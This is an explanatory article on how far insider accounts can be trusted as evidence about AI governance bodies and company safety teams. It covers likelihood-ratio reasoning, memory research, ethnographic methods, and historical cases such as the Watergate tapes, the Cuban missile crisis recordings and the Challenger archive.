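# Insider accounts as evidence about how AI governance bodies and lab safety teams work

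## What insider accounts are and what they are used to prove

An insider account is a first-hand report, by someone who took part, of how a body or team worked or reached a decision. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), most such accounts come from people who have worked at the companies that build the most capable AI models, or have sat on the boards and expert groups that advise those companies and governments on risk. For example, an engineer might explain in an essay why she resigned, or a former director might answer questions under oath. Legislators, journalists and researchers cite these accounts as evidence of how decisions about AI are made, often because they have little other evidence.

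This is because the meetings are closed, the documents are confidential, and the official statements come from the organisation whose conduct is in question. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers deliberately disclosed most of the information that circulates about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a rule required it. They do not disclose much. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers against 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier, but they had changed many of the indicators and added new companies in between, so the fall is less certain than the low level. Two of the indicators cover how a company divides its computing power among its teams and how it organises the staff who build and release a model, both of which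 many employees could describe roughly from memory.

Promises of openness also come with exceptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by Microsoft to publish a model's risk classification and the relevant evaluations, while taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information". Microsoft will initially decide what is sensitive. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the case for whistleblowers by arguing that they have proved especially useful in cases of corporate wrongdoing, where the company knows far more than outsiders do, and that trade secrecy puts AI in a similar position.

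### The bodies and what each can decide

A governance body is a group with a formal role in steering AI, such as a company's board or an official expert group. A safety team is the staff at an AI company responsible for finding, measuring or reducing the risks of its systems. What a member of either can credibly report depends on what the group can see and decide.

An official expert group advises a public authority. The European Commission's *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) defines the Commission's groups as consultative, which means that they help to prepare laws and policies but the Commission is free to ignore their advice. They adopt opinions by consensus if possible and otherwise by simple majority, and members who lose a vote may annex their reasons. Deliberations are public only if a majority of members wants that and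 the Commission's departments agree. Members are bound by professional secrecy. The departments must publish minutes, but a Commission secretariat normally drafts them, and the Commission may withhold documents to protect commercial interests or its own decision-making. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wanted the public to be able to follow deliberations in detail and to know whose views influenced the Commission. In its reply, the Commission defended closed discussions on the ground that experts should be able to contribute freely.

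*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Such a board may advise the directors, review a planned release, check risk assessments or receive complaints from whistleblowers. Its decisions seldom bind the company. A company can promise by contract to follow an outside board's rulings, but it faces at most contractual liability if it breaks that promise, and an internal board can hardly bind the company legally at all. The one exception Schuett and colleagues knew of in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what it removes from Facebook and Instagram. Members of other boards influence their companies mainly by going public or resigning, so a board member's public statement may be both a report and a way to put pressure on the company.

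A company's board of directors sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. But many directors work part-time and, as Schuett and colleagues point out, rely on information from the managers they supervise. A director who took part in a vote can therefore have little inside knowledge of the laboratory work it was about.

Safety teams are closer to that work and further from the decision. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked its Preparedness team to research, evaluate, monitor and forecast risks, and to report to a Safety Advisory Group made up of staff from across the company. (Whether the team still exists is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites both a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026 and the company's denial.) Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*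 of April 2025, the advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states more directly that the group's guidance goes to the leadership "for final decisions".

Later company documents give OpenAI more discretion over when to involve its advisory group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, provides for a written justification whenever OpenAI accepts a risk, informed by the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a later post from November, says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Outsiders can't tell from this wording whether the group saw a particular model or whether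 the leadership overruled it, though someone who was there might know. A court would not necessarily find out either, because a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may break no existing law, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes.

### Four kinds of claim

People use insider accounts to prove four kinds of claim. An event claim is that something happened, such as a vote, a deletion, or a launch on a certain date. A procedure claim is about how an organisation regularly makes decisions and who can block them. A motive claim is about why a person or organisation decided as it did. A pattern claim extends what one insider saw to the whole organisation or industry.

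Suppose a former employee of an imaginary AI company says, "the launch was approved before the test results were in". Read narrowly, this is an event claim that combines an approval, an arrival of results and the order of the two. To know it at first hand, the speaker must have been present at the approval or read the message that gave it, and must also know when the results arrived. Many employees would have witnessed only one of the two events. A tester, for example, knows when she sent her results but may have heard about the approval from a colleague. It is also unclear who gave the approval, and whether they gave a final go-ahead or set a provisional date that a bad result could still have moved. "The test results" might mean the results of every test or only the last one.

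After some retelling the sentence becomes "they approve launches before the results are in". This is now a claim about procedure, and one launch is not enough evidence for it. The speaker would need to have followed several launches, or to know the rule in force and how people applied it. She would also need to know whether the safety team, an executive or the board could have stopped the launch, and what happened when someone tried. An employee who joined four months earlier may be right about the event but not know whether it was an exception.

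Some insiders also make claims about motive, such as that decision-makers approved a product early because a competitor was about to release a rival one. To support such a claim, the speaker would have had to hear the decision-makers give their reasons or read those reasons in a document from the time, and even that would establish only the reasons they gave. Most employees who talk about motive are inferring it, typically from timing. An outsider who knows the dates can make the same inference about equally well, so the insider often has less of an advantage on this point than the listener supposes.

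By the end, the claim is that the company does not wait for its tests, or that no AI company does. To support the claim about the whole company, an insider would need to have seen many teams and many launches. No single job gives anyone a comparable view of the industry. Several people in different positions could support the claim together if those who speak up do not differ too much from those who stay quiet.

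No one in this chain has to be dishonest. Each step is small, and it is frequently the listener who takes it.

### How far an account should move a listener

Even a narrow claim about an event from a well-placed speaker can be wrong. One way to work out how much the account should count is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the account is if its claim is true than if it is false. In-Mind's *Are victim or eyewitness statements credible?* describes a similar comparison proposed by psychologists who assess witness statements. The assessor estimates how likely the statement is if the suspect is guilty and how likely it is if the suspect is innocent. The second estimate is needed because a credible-sounding statement can fit both scenarios, for instance when the witness sincerely remembers something that did not happen.

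In the imaginary launch, the event claim is that the approval came first. Before hearing from anyone, an outsider gives this claim a 20% probability, which is called the prior probability. The insider would make the claim with 60% probability if it were true, since people often keep quiet about true things, and with 10% probability if it were false, through a lie, a misunderstanding or a slip of memory. The ratio of these two probabilities is 60% / 10% = 6.

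Suppose there are 100 such launches. The approval came first in 20 of them, and insiders say so in 12 of those. Insiders also say so in 8 of the 80 launches where it did not come first. The statement is therefore true for 12 of the 20 people who make it, so hearing it raises the probability that the approval came first from 20% to 60%. In odds, the prior of 1 to 4 is multiplied by 6 to give 6 to 4.

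If the company had passed the insider over for promotion, her grievance might raise the probability that she would make the statement falsely from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratio would then drop to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The hundred launches would still produce 12 true statements, but they would now produce 32 false ones, and 12 out of 44 is about 27%. Her account would raise the outsider's estimate by only seven percentage points.

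A grievance does not by itself discredit the person who has it. This one weakened her account only by raising the second number, the probability that she would make the statement if it were false. If it had merely made her readier to talk, raising 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.15, the ratio would still be 6 and the probability still 60%. A motive to speak matters only to the extent that it makes false statements more likely relative to true ones. Nearly everyone who speaks has some motive, so a critic who points to one still has to show that it would have produced this statement even if the statement were false. Experienced assessors seem to reason similarly. *Professionals experienced with Statement Validity Assessment focus on statement characteristics* (2026) reports on an online study in which 325 German professionals judged a witness's testimony in written scenarios. Those with experience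 of the method, which rates testimony by its content, paid more attention to the features of the statement than to a possible motive to lie. The finding does not establish whether they judge well.

Each claim a speaker makes needs its own ratio. The passed-over employee would take a big risk by inventing an approval date, because a single email could refute it. She could embellish a story about why her managers hurried with much less risk, and she could more easily believe a false one sincerely. So her grievance may badly weaken her claim about the motive while barely weakening her claim about the event.

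Doubting a witness is also different from doubting what the witness reports. *Legal idioms*, a framework for reasoning about evidence in court, treats a witness's reliability as a separate question from whether the reported event happened. If an insider would have made the statement whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outsider's estimate returns to 20%, so the account makes the claim neither more nor less probable.

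A surprising claim starts with a lower prior, and if that prior is 5%, a ratio of 6 raises the probability only to 24%. McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that testimony to something improbable can lower a witness's credibility and still substantially confirm what the witness reports, and that agreement between independent witnesses can restore the lost credibility. A second insider with the same ratio would raise the 24% to about 65%, but only if the two accounts are independent. Two employees who heard the story from the same colleague should count as little more than one.

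All of these figures are invented, and for a real insider they would be guesses. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, warned in a discussion of expert evidence in court that using likelihood ratios for everything can let unsubstantiated assumptions drive the conclusion instead of data. With insider accounts, asking for the second number is more useful than any estimate of it.

### Author, audience and penalty

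The kinds of account differ in who writes them, for whom, and in what happens to an author who gets caught in a falsehood.

| Kind of account | Author | Main audience | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research done from inside | A researcher who works in the organisation or joins its activities | Other researchers, and often the organisation itself | Rejection or retraction, loss of professional standing |
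| Statement by a member of an advisory body | An expert who usually has another job | Policymakers, the press, the expert's own profession | Contradiction by fellow members, fewer invitations |
| Departure statement: a public letter, essay or post that explains why someone left | A former employee | Former colleagues, the press, legislators | Contradiction by colleagues, possibly a defamation suit |
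| Sworn testimony | Anyone whom a court or legislature calls | Judges, juries, legislators, opposing lawyers | Prosecution for perjury |

An insider's position and audience both affect the content of their account. Schuett and colleagues suggest that management's reports might be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, and advise ethics boards to check one against the other. They offer this as a caution, not a measurement, but it is a sensible starting assumption. Reporters have developed their own tests for the same problem.

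A penalty for speaking differs from a penalty for falsehood, though the two are easy to confuse. The professional secrecy that binds members of European expert groups applies to accurate disclosures as much as to inaccurate ones, and employers can retaliate against truthful people too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Over 90% were insiders, only 13% reported anonymously, and speaking harmed career prospects in 43% to 57% of cases. These shares may not hold for whistleblowers at large, because lists of notable cases probably favour the dramatic ones. Such sacrifices strengthen an account only if people accept them more readily for a true statement than for a false one, although people often treat them as a mark of truthfulness in themselves.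 In the example, a penalty that halves both 0.6 and 0.1 leaves the ratio at 6. It is plausible that people accept less sacrifice for a deliberate lie than for the truth, but much less plausible that they do so for an honest mistake.

An oath affects the second number, the probability of a false statement. If the threat of prosecution cut it from 0.1 to 0.05 and left the 0.6 unchanged, the ratio would double to 12 and the outsider would end up 75% confident. But perjury law punishes only statements that the witness knows to be false, so it doesn't prevent errors of memory. It also deters lies about dates, votes and documents more than lies about someone else's motives, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a witness did not believe her own reading of those motives.

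## How insiders' memories compare with recordings and archives

Outsiders can rarely check what an insider says about a closed meeting, but in a few cases a recording or a large archive became public and allowed them to. The best-known examples come from American politics and spaceflight. Much like a former director or engineer of an AI company, the people involved took part in closed, high-stakes decisions and described them later, when everyone knew the outcome.

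### John Dean and the Watergate tapes

In June 1973 John Dean, President Richard Nixon's former counsel, testified to a Senate committee about the Watergate affair. A year earlier, police had arrested five men who planned to tap the telephones of the Democratic National Committee on Nixon's behalf, and White House officials had tried to conceal their own involvement. Dean's opening statement ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings. He had kept no notes or diary, and said he had used newspaper clippings to work out what he had been doing at each point. Soon afterwards the committee learned that Nixon had secretly recorded the conversations in his office.

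In *John Dean's Memory*, the psychologist Neisser (1981) treated Dean's testimony and the published transcripts as if they had come from a memory experiment. He could compare only two conversations, because no others in the testimony had a transcript that seemed unedited.

The earlier conversation took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, but nobody more senior. Dean had been responsible for keeping the investigation away from the White House and expected praise. Nine months later he testified that Nixon had asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and said that chief of staff Robert Haldeman had kept Nixon posted on Dean's work. According to Dean, Nixon was also pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the minor figures. Dean testified that he had declined to take the credit and had warned that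 the affair might some day unravel.

According to the transcript, nobody said any of this, even in gist, at the start of the meeting, where Dean had placed it. Later in the meeting Dean told Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down" by election day, nearly the opposite of the warning he remembered giving. Nixon eventually complimented him on "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not report that phrase. Neisser argues that Dean described the meeting as he thought it should have gone, with himself at the centre and wiser than he had been.

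Dean did much better on the conversation of 21 March 1973, which he had requested to tell Nixon how serious the situation had become. His account of the first hour matches the transcript in substance. He had prepared a report, delivered it with few interruptions and probably gone over it many times since. He correctly remembered telling Nixon about a "cancer" on the presidency, a phrase he had planned and used more than once, though he wrongly added that he had said it would kill the president himself.

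Haldeman then joined Nixon and Dean for about another 45 minutes, which Dean's testimony about that day barely mentions. Both before and after Haldeman came in, Nixon said repeatedly that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars who were blackmailing the White House. Dean remembered those remarks but placed them in a meeting on 13 March, eight days too early, and the transcript of that meeting doesn't contain them. He claimed to recall "very vividly" how Nixon had rolled back his chair and leaned over to Haldeman as he spoke.

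Neisser nonetheless thought Dean was right about what mattered. There was a cover-up, and Nixon knew about it, wanted it to succeed and was prepared to pay for silence. Neisser called memories like Dean's "repisodic", meaning that what feels like the memory of one episode represents something that happened repeatedly. Dean had learned from many meetings what Nixon wanted, and he conveyed it through scenes that had not happened as he described them. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) summarise the case in the same way in their review of research on memory for conversation.

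Dean remembered a practice that went on for months more accurately than who said what on which day, even though event claims cover less than claims about a procedure or a pattern and so might seem safer. Dean had seen the practice himself many times, so his accuracy about it doesn't support an insider who generalises from one launch to a whole company. His errors are a reason to doubt the employee in the imaginary launch, who said that the approval came before the test results. The order of two events a few days apart is the sort of detail that Dean got wrong while, in Neisser's view, he was trying to tell the truth.

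A difficulty with Neisser's verdict is that he reached it, as he acknowledges, after the trials had vindicated Dean. The senators in 1973 did not yet know how the trials would end. A witness who was wrong about Nixon's role could also have described plausible scenes that never happened, and nobody could have known then that Dean's were true at a deeper level.

Cross-examination did not separate the accurate parts of Dean's testimony from the inaccurate ones. When Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words, Dean hedged, admitted he could not recall one statement, and then agreed that some words of praise were close to exact. He also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that does not appear in the transcript. Neisser suspects that the questioning made Dean more credible overall, because he seemed to have a good memory for gist and the occasional exact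 word.

### Robert Kennedy and the missile crisis recordings

Dean testified under oath and expected hostile questions, but Robert Kennedy wrote about the Cuban missile crisis under neither constraint. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missile bases in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, known as ExComm, to consider an air strike, an invasion or a naval blockade. He chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union later withdrew its missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, described the meetings in *Thirteen Days*, a memoir published in 1969, after his death, that shaped most later accounts.

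The president had recorded many of the meetings. Sheldon Stern, then the historian at the John F. Kennedy Library, was by his own account the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes. In 2012 he compared claims from the memoir with the recordings in *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, published by History News Network.

The most important discrepancy concerns what Robert Kennedy wanted. In the memoir he supports the blockade against advisers who want military action. On the tapes of 16 October, the first day, he favours an invasion, arguing that an air strike would be too weak because the Soviets could send more missiles. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes him wondering aloud whether the United States could find a pretext, such as to "sink the Maine again or something", a reference to the ship whose loss preceded the 1898 war with Spain. The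 memoir's version favoured Kennedy, who was by then remembered as a man of peace.

Another concerns the reply that ended the crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had asked in one letter only for a promise not to invade Cuba, then in a second had also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy wrote that he had suggested answering the first and ignoring the second, and that others had supported him. On the tape of that morning's meeting, as White points out, three other officials make essentially this suggestion before Kennedy says anything, and a fourth had sent a similar proposal from New York. The story gave Kennedy credit that belonged to colleagues. It also favoured the administration, since according to Stern its original purpose was to hide the president's agreement to trade the missiles in Turkey.

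Kennedy wrote that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had other duties and frequently could not attend the meetings, but Rusk was at 19 of the 20 that were recorded. Stern says Rusk was also the only participant who openly challenged Kennedy's more aggressive proposals, so the error left a critic out of Kennedy's account.

Other participants' recollections have also proved unreliable. Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American memory* has chapters on "the mythmaking of Robert McNamara", the secretary of defense, and "the selective memory of McGeorge Bundy", the national security adviser.

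Faulty memory may not explain all of this. Stern raises the possibility that Kennedy had access to the tapes and used them selectively. He also thinks Kennedy probably first meant to publish the book in time for his brother's 1964 re-election campaign. After the president's assassination, an aide who had read a draft reportedly said that he thought Kennedy's brother had been president during the crisis, and Kennedy is said to have answered: "He's not running, and I am." The anecdote would be good evidence of a motive, but it is itself an insider account that nobody can check. Stern heard it from a former White House staff member in 2011, almost half a century later, and a second version has a different reply.

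Stern and White agree on the main discrepancies but disagree about how much to conclude from them. Stern writes that Kennedy was confrontational and hawkish throughout the crisis, while White finds that he wavered. By 18 October Kennedy was worrying about the morality of a surprise attack, a point he took from a colleague, George Ball. On 19 October he argued passionately for the blockade, much as the memoir says. The next day he wanted to combine it with an air strike if the Soviets kept building, and on 25 October he suggested that bombing the missiles might be better than a clash at sea. White's source for 19 October is a written record of the meeting by Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, so a historian who trusted only the recordings could miss the best evidence in Kennedy's favour. White's more moderate reading seems better supported, but it still contradicts the memoir on who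 led.

Records can mislead in other ways. Robert Kennedy's biographer, Arthur Schlesinger, found a quotation in Kennedy's papers warning on the first day of the crisis that bombing the missile sites would "kill an awful lot of people". Schlesinger took this as proof that Kennedy had opposed military action from the start. In fact, Kennedy said it while arguing that bombing was inadequate and the country should invade. Schlesinger could not have known this, because the tapes were still closed. The published transcripts also contained errors. According to History News Network, the centre responsible for them announced a website in 2003 where outside scholars could correct them.

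### The Challenger archive

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against it in a teleconference with NASA. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers.

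The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster described managers who had ignored warnings and broken NASA's own rules under pressure to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case because she was looking for an organisation that had violated rules. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that it seemed to be a typical case of misconduct.

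Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, explains how the archive changed her mind. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified before the commission. She also watched videos of the hearings, obtained the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch, and interviewed many of those involved. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial alleged violations in detail and found that each action had complied with NASA's rules.

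The commission misunderstood what NASA meant by "waive". After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before each of that year's remaining flights. The commission thought he had ignored a ban on flying. Under NASA's procedures, however, a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was a signed document recording an exception after that review.

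In another example, the commission reported that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. Ray had actually written that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and had listed changes that would make it acceptable. He later joined the team that carried them out.

Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from a mistake rather than misconduct. Engineers and managers had repeatedly found unexpected O-ring damage, analysed it, and together accepted it as a tolerable risk. Each successful flight became a precedent for the next. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which conduct that looks deviant to outsiders gradually becomes normal to the people doing it.

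She also explains how a conscientious commission could have gone wrong. It had only three months, so it searched a computer database for names and key words and relied on staff to recommend witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers in the teleconference, it heard only the seven who had opposed the launch. Even if all seven testified truthfully, the commission would have had a misleading picture of the debate.

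Vaughan's evidence is stronger on procedure than on the teleconference. Documents can establish what the rules were and whether people followed them, so her correction of the commission's claims about procedure is convincing. But she had no recording of the teleconference, so for that crucial evening she too depended on insider accounts, taken from interviews with the 34 participants after the accident. She could at least compare these accounts. The participants had sat in three different places, and until they read her draft they knew only what had happened at their own site and what others had said on the line.

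The private discussion in which Thiokol's executives overruled its engineers is particularly hard to reconstruct. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) compares Vaughan's reading with the 2009 memoir of Allan McDonald, a senior Thiokol manager who opposed the launch and refused to sign the recommendation for it. McDonald quotes an executive telling the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", one of the most famous lines of the affair. But he was in Florida, and his account of the discussion in Utah relies on what colleagues told him. He did know the commercial background first-hand. NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol over a billion dollars. *O-rings and production pressure* infers from this that the executives put business before safety. Vaughan replies to that kind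 of inference by noting that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including McDonald, had not accused anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan mostly persuasive but thinks she seems to have had relatively limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern about the O-rings may have been greater than the documents suggest. He also objects that her argument that there was no misconduct too often amounts to showing that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". This is a good objection, since a manager can follow every procedure and still approve a launch mainly because of the schedule, and the signed waivers would not show this.

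Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, is much harsher. He argues that the word "mistake" hides choices for which people were responsible, and he cites evidence from Vaughan's own book, including her statement that top officials purposefully weakened the internal safety system. He thinks that breaking no rule does not excuse the managers who kept the engineers' objections from their superiors. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most vigorously, made a related complaint after reading Vaughan's draft, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Of the interviewees who read the draft, only he objected to more than minor points. These disagreements are largely about blame, and more documents would not necessarily settle them.

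### Why sincere insiders get things wrong

The Dean, Kennedy and Challenger cases establish that a well-placed, confident witness can be wrong about words, dates and his own importance, but not how often this happens. The cases are famous partly because the accounts were disputed, and a memoir that agreed with the tapes would have attracted less attention. Nobody has compared a random sample of insiders' accounts with recordings. Neisser checked two of the dozens of conversations that Dean described, and he guessed that Dean's ambition made him reconstruct more than most people would. Experiments can't measure how often real insiders are wrong either, but they can isolate the causes of error because the experimenter knows what actually happened.

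One cause is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some of them nothing about the result and told the others that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, whether or not it had. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about a third, while those told that the British had won gave it more than half. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and they still gave it too high a probability.

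The bias also affects people's memory of their own predictions. Before Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities to events they believed had happened. Dean's imaginary warning that the cover-up might unravel looks like an example, though he also had an obvious interest in having given such a warning.

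Hindsight bias most affects claims about motive, such as "they knew it was dangerous and went ahead anyway". An insider may accurately remember that a colleague raised a problem but forget how many other problems people raised that month and how minor this one seemed. They may also remember a passing doubt as a clear warning. The bias is much less likely to distort a claim that a meeting took place. A record made at the time, before the outcome was known, is protected from hindsight bias, which is one reason researchers who work inside organisations keep field notes.

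Insiders can also be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked. In other studies, outsiders who only read about a situation guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about why anyone would act that way, instead of observing their own thinking.

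Later critics thought this went too far. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that each participant in such a study sees only one condition and so cannot detect an effect that appears only when researchers compare groups. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argued that the stockings' position may not have been the immediate cause of shoppers' choices. If shoppers inspected the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse, they were correct to deny that they had chosen it for its position. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a more useful distinction between people's reports of what they were attending to during a task, which are fairly accurate if given at the time or soon afterwards, and the general reasons they give later, which are less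 accurate.

Here too, the claims most likely to be wrong are about motive, in this case the speaker's own. Suppose a board member explains a year later why she voted to remove an executive. She can probably name considerations she consciously weighed, especially if she wrote them down. She is less able to tell whether they decided her vote, or whether it depended on who spoke first or how a colleague framed the question. If she can be wrong about her own reasons, her explanation of why the other members voted as they did deserves even less weight.

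The last mechanism is self-justification, in which people who have endured a lot for a choice come to see it as better than they otherwise would. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, recruited 63 college women for a discussion group on the psychology of sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, others read milder words, and a third set read nothing. All then heard the same recording of a discussion, which the researchers had made as dull as possible. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion most favourably. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) found a similar effect with electric shocks. Severe shocks raised people's ratings of a dull group if the shocks were a condition of joining it, but not if they seemed to belong to a separate study.

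These are small, old experiments, and newer work has weakened the theory behind them, that people change their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of inconsistency. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested another classic prediction of that theory in 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants. They asked students to write in favour of a policy the students opposed. Students who felt free to refuse should have changed their views more than those who felt they had no choice, but they did not. The replication did not test severe initiations, but it is a reason to treat self-justification as a plausible risk rather than an established fact about everyone who makes a sacrifice.

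If the effect is real outside the laboratory, it would distort claims about patterns most, because a judgement such as "the whole company is reckless" is easier to adjust than the date of a launch. Someone who gave up a salary to leave would have a reason to judge the company too harshly, and a colleague who turned down other offers to stay would have a similar reason to judge it too kindly.

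## Research done from inside the organisation

Researchers who study an organisation from inside can misremember and justify themselves like any other insider. Their accounts differ from those of other insiders mainly because researchers decide in advance to collect evidence, write it down while events are still unfolding, and explain their procedure so that others can criticise it.

Three methods are common. In participant observation, the researcher joins a group's activities and keeps systematic notes. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students worked regular shifts as junior analysts in a security operations centre, an office that investigates signs of cyberattacks. In insider action research, a member of an organisation changes a practice there and studies the result. In autoethnography, the writer's own experience is the main data.

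### From experience to data

A researcher first needs access. The two students earned it by handling the same cases as everyone else, so the analysts treated them as part of the team. *Capturing the Unobservable in AI Development* (Wu, 2024) draws on fieldwork in the AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing states. Wu noticed a "skill-to-access" ratio: the better a researcher can program, the more the developers trust them and the more of the technical work they get to see. Researchers who see a lot have therefore usually done some of the work they are studying. They also have to manage the impression they make. The textbook chapter *Participant Observation* warns that the method involves deception, since people have to feel comfortable with the observer.

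Next, the researcher takes dated notes during events or soon afterwards, before anyone knows the outcome. Wu kept his observations of what people said and did apart from his reflections on what it meant, so a reader who doubts a reflection can still use the observation. At the imaginary AI company, "the head of testing said on Monday that the results would arrive on Friday" would be an observation, and "nobody was going to wait for them" would be a reflection.

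The notes soon become too long to remember, so the researcher codes them, labelling each passage with a word or phrase for its subject, such as "delay" or "overruled", and then comparing all the passages under the same label. Coding makes it harder to base a conclusion on one memorable scene. Becker (1958), in *Problems of Inference and Proof in Participant Observation*, also advised observers to record whether a person volunteered a statement or made it in answer to a question, and whether colleagues were listening. A developer's complaint about a safety review is better evidence of her team's outlook if she makes it to teammates over lunch than if she makes it to a researcher who has just asked about safety reviews.

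The researcher also looks for contrary cases, which someone writing to defend a decision has little reason to do. If the notes suggest that executives overrule the safety team whenever a deadline is near, the researcher looks in them for times when executives moved a deadline on the team's advice, and narrows or drops the claim if there are any.

Colleagues then review the analysis, and often the people it describes do too. Vaughan, for example, sent her Challenger draft to her interviewees. This review is more delicate in a company. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024) points out that a researcher can often hide a company's identity from the public but not a team's identity from its own management, so employees may suffer for what they said. It recommends that each person check their quotations and the description of their behaviour before management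 clears the text under a non-disclosure agreement. These checks catch mistakes, but they also let people remove embarrassing material before readers see it.

Many researchers publish a short statement of their own position, a form of reflexive writing in which authors examine how their position shaped what they saw and concluded. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of AI safety and ethics experts, discloses that all its authors are academics in computer and information science and that three of them also work on technical AI safety. Readers can learn the authors' backgrounds from such a disclosure, but not which result they were hoping for.

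Even researchers who take every step seldom publish their notes. Steven Lubet, whose 2017 book *Interrogating Ethnography* criticised common practices in the field, recalls in Social Science Space's *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (2021) that three sociologists devoted almost a whole section of a review article on data transparency to answering him. Unpublished notes are an especially serious problem in a study of a closed company, because outsiders have to trust the researcher's selection from them.

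### Watching people or asking them

Interviews cost less than months of fieldwork and can cover many organisations, but Howard Becker and Blanche Geer argued in *Participant Observation and Interviewing* (1957) that they miss a great deal. An observer sees an event, knows what led up to it, and hears participants explain it before and after, while an interviewer gets only what people noticed, can put into words and are willing to tell. In their study of medical students, Becker and Geer heard students call certain patients "crocks", and worked out from how the word was used on the wards that it meant patients with many complaints but no physical illness the students could learn from. An interviewer might never have heard the word, or might have taken it for just an insult.

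Martin Trow replied in the same year that no method is best for every purpose, and that researchers should choose one to suit their question. An observer at a safety team's meetings, for example, would learn who objects to a launch, but not that two silent members also had doubts. Those members might tell an interviewer in private.

The argument returned in 2014 with *Talk Is Cheap*, in which the sociologists Jerolmack and Khan claimed that what people say is often a poor predictor of how they act. They accused many interview and survey researchers of an "attitudinal fallacy", the error of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, called the concern about whether attitudes match behaviour misguided and defended using several methods. *The "Attitudinal Fallacy"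 Is a Fallacy* (2014) also argued for using many methods. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan*, wanted only to moderate the criticism.

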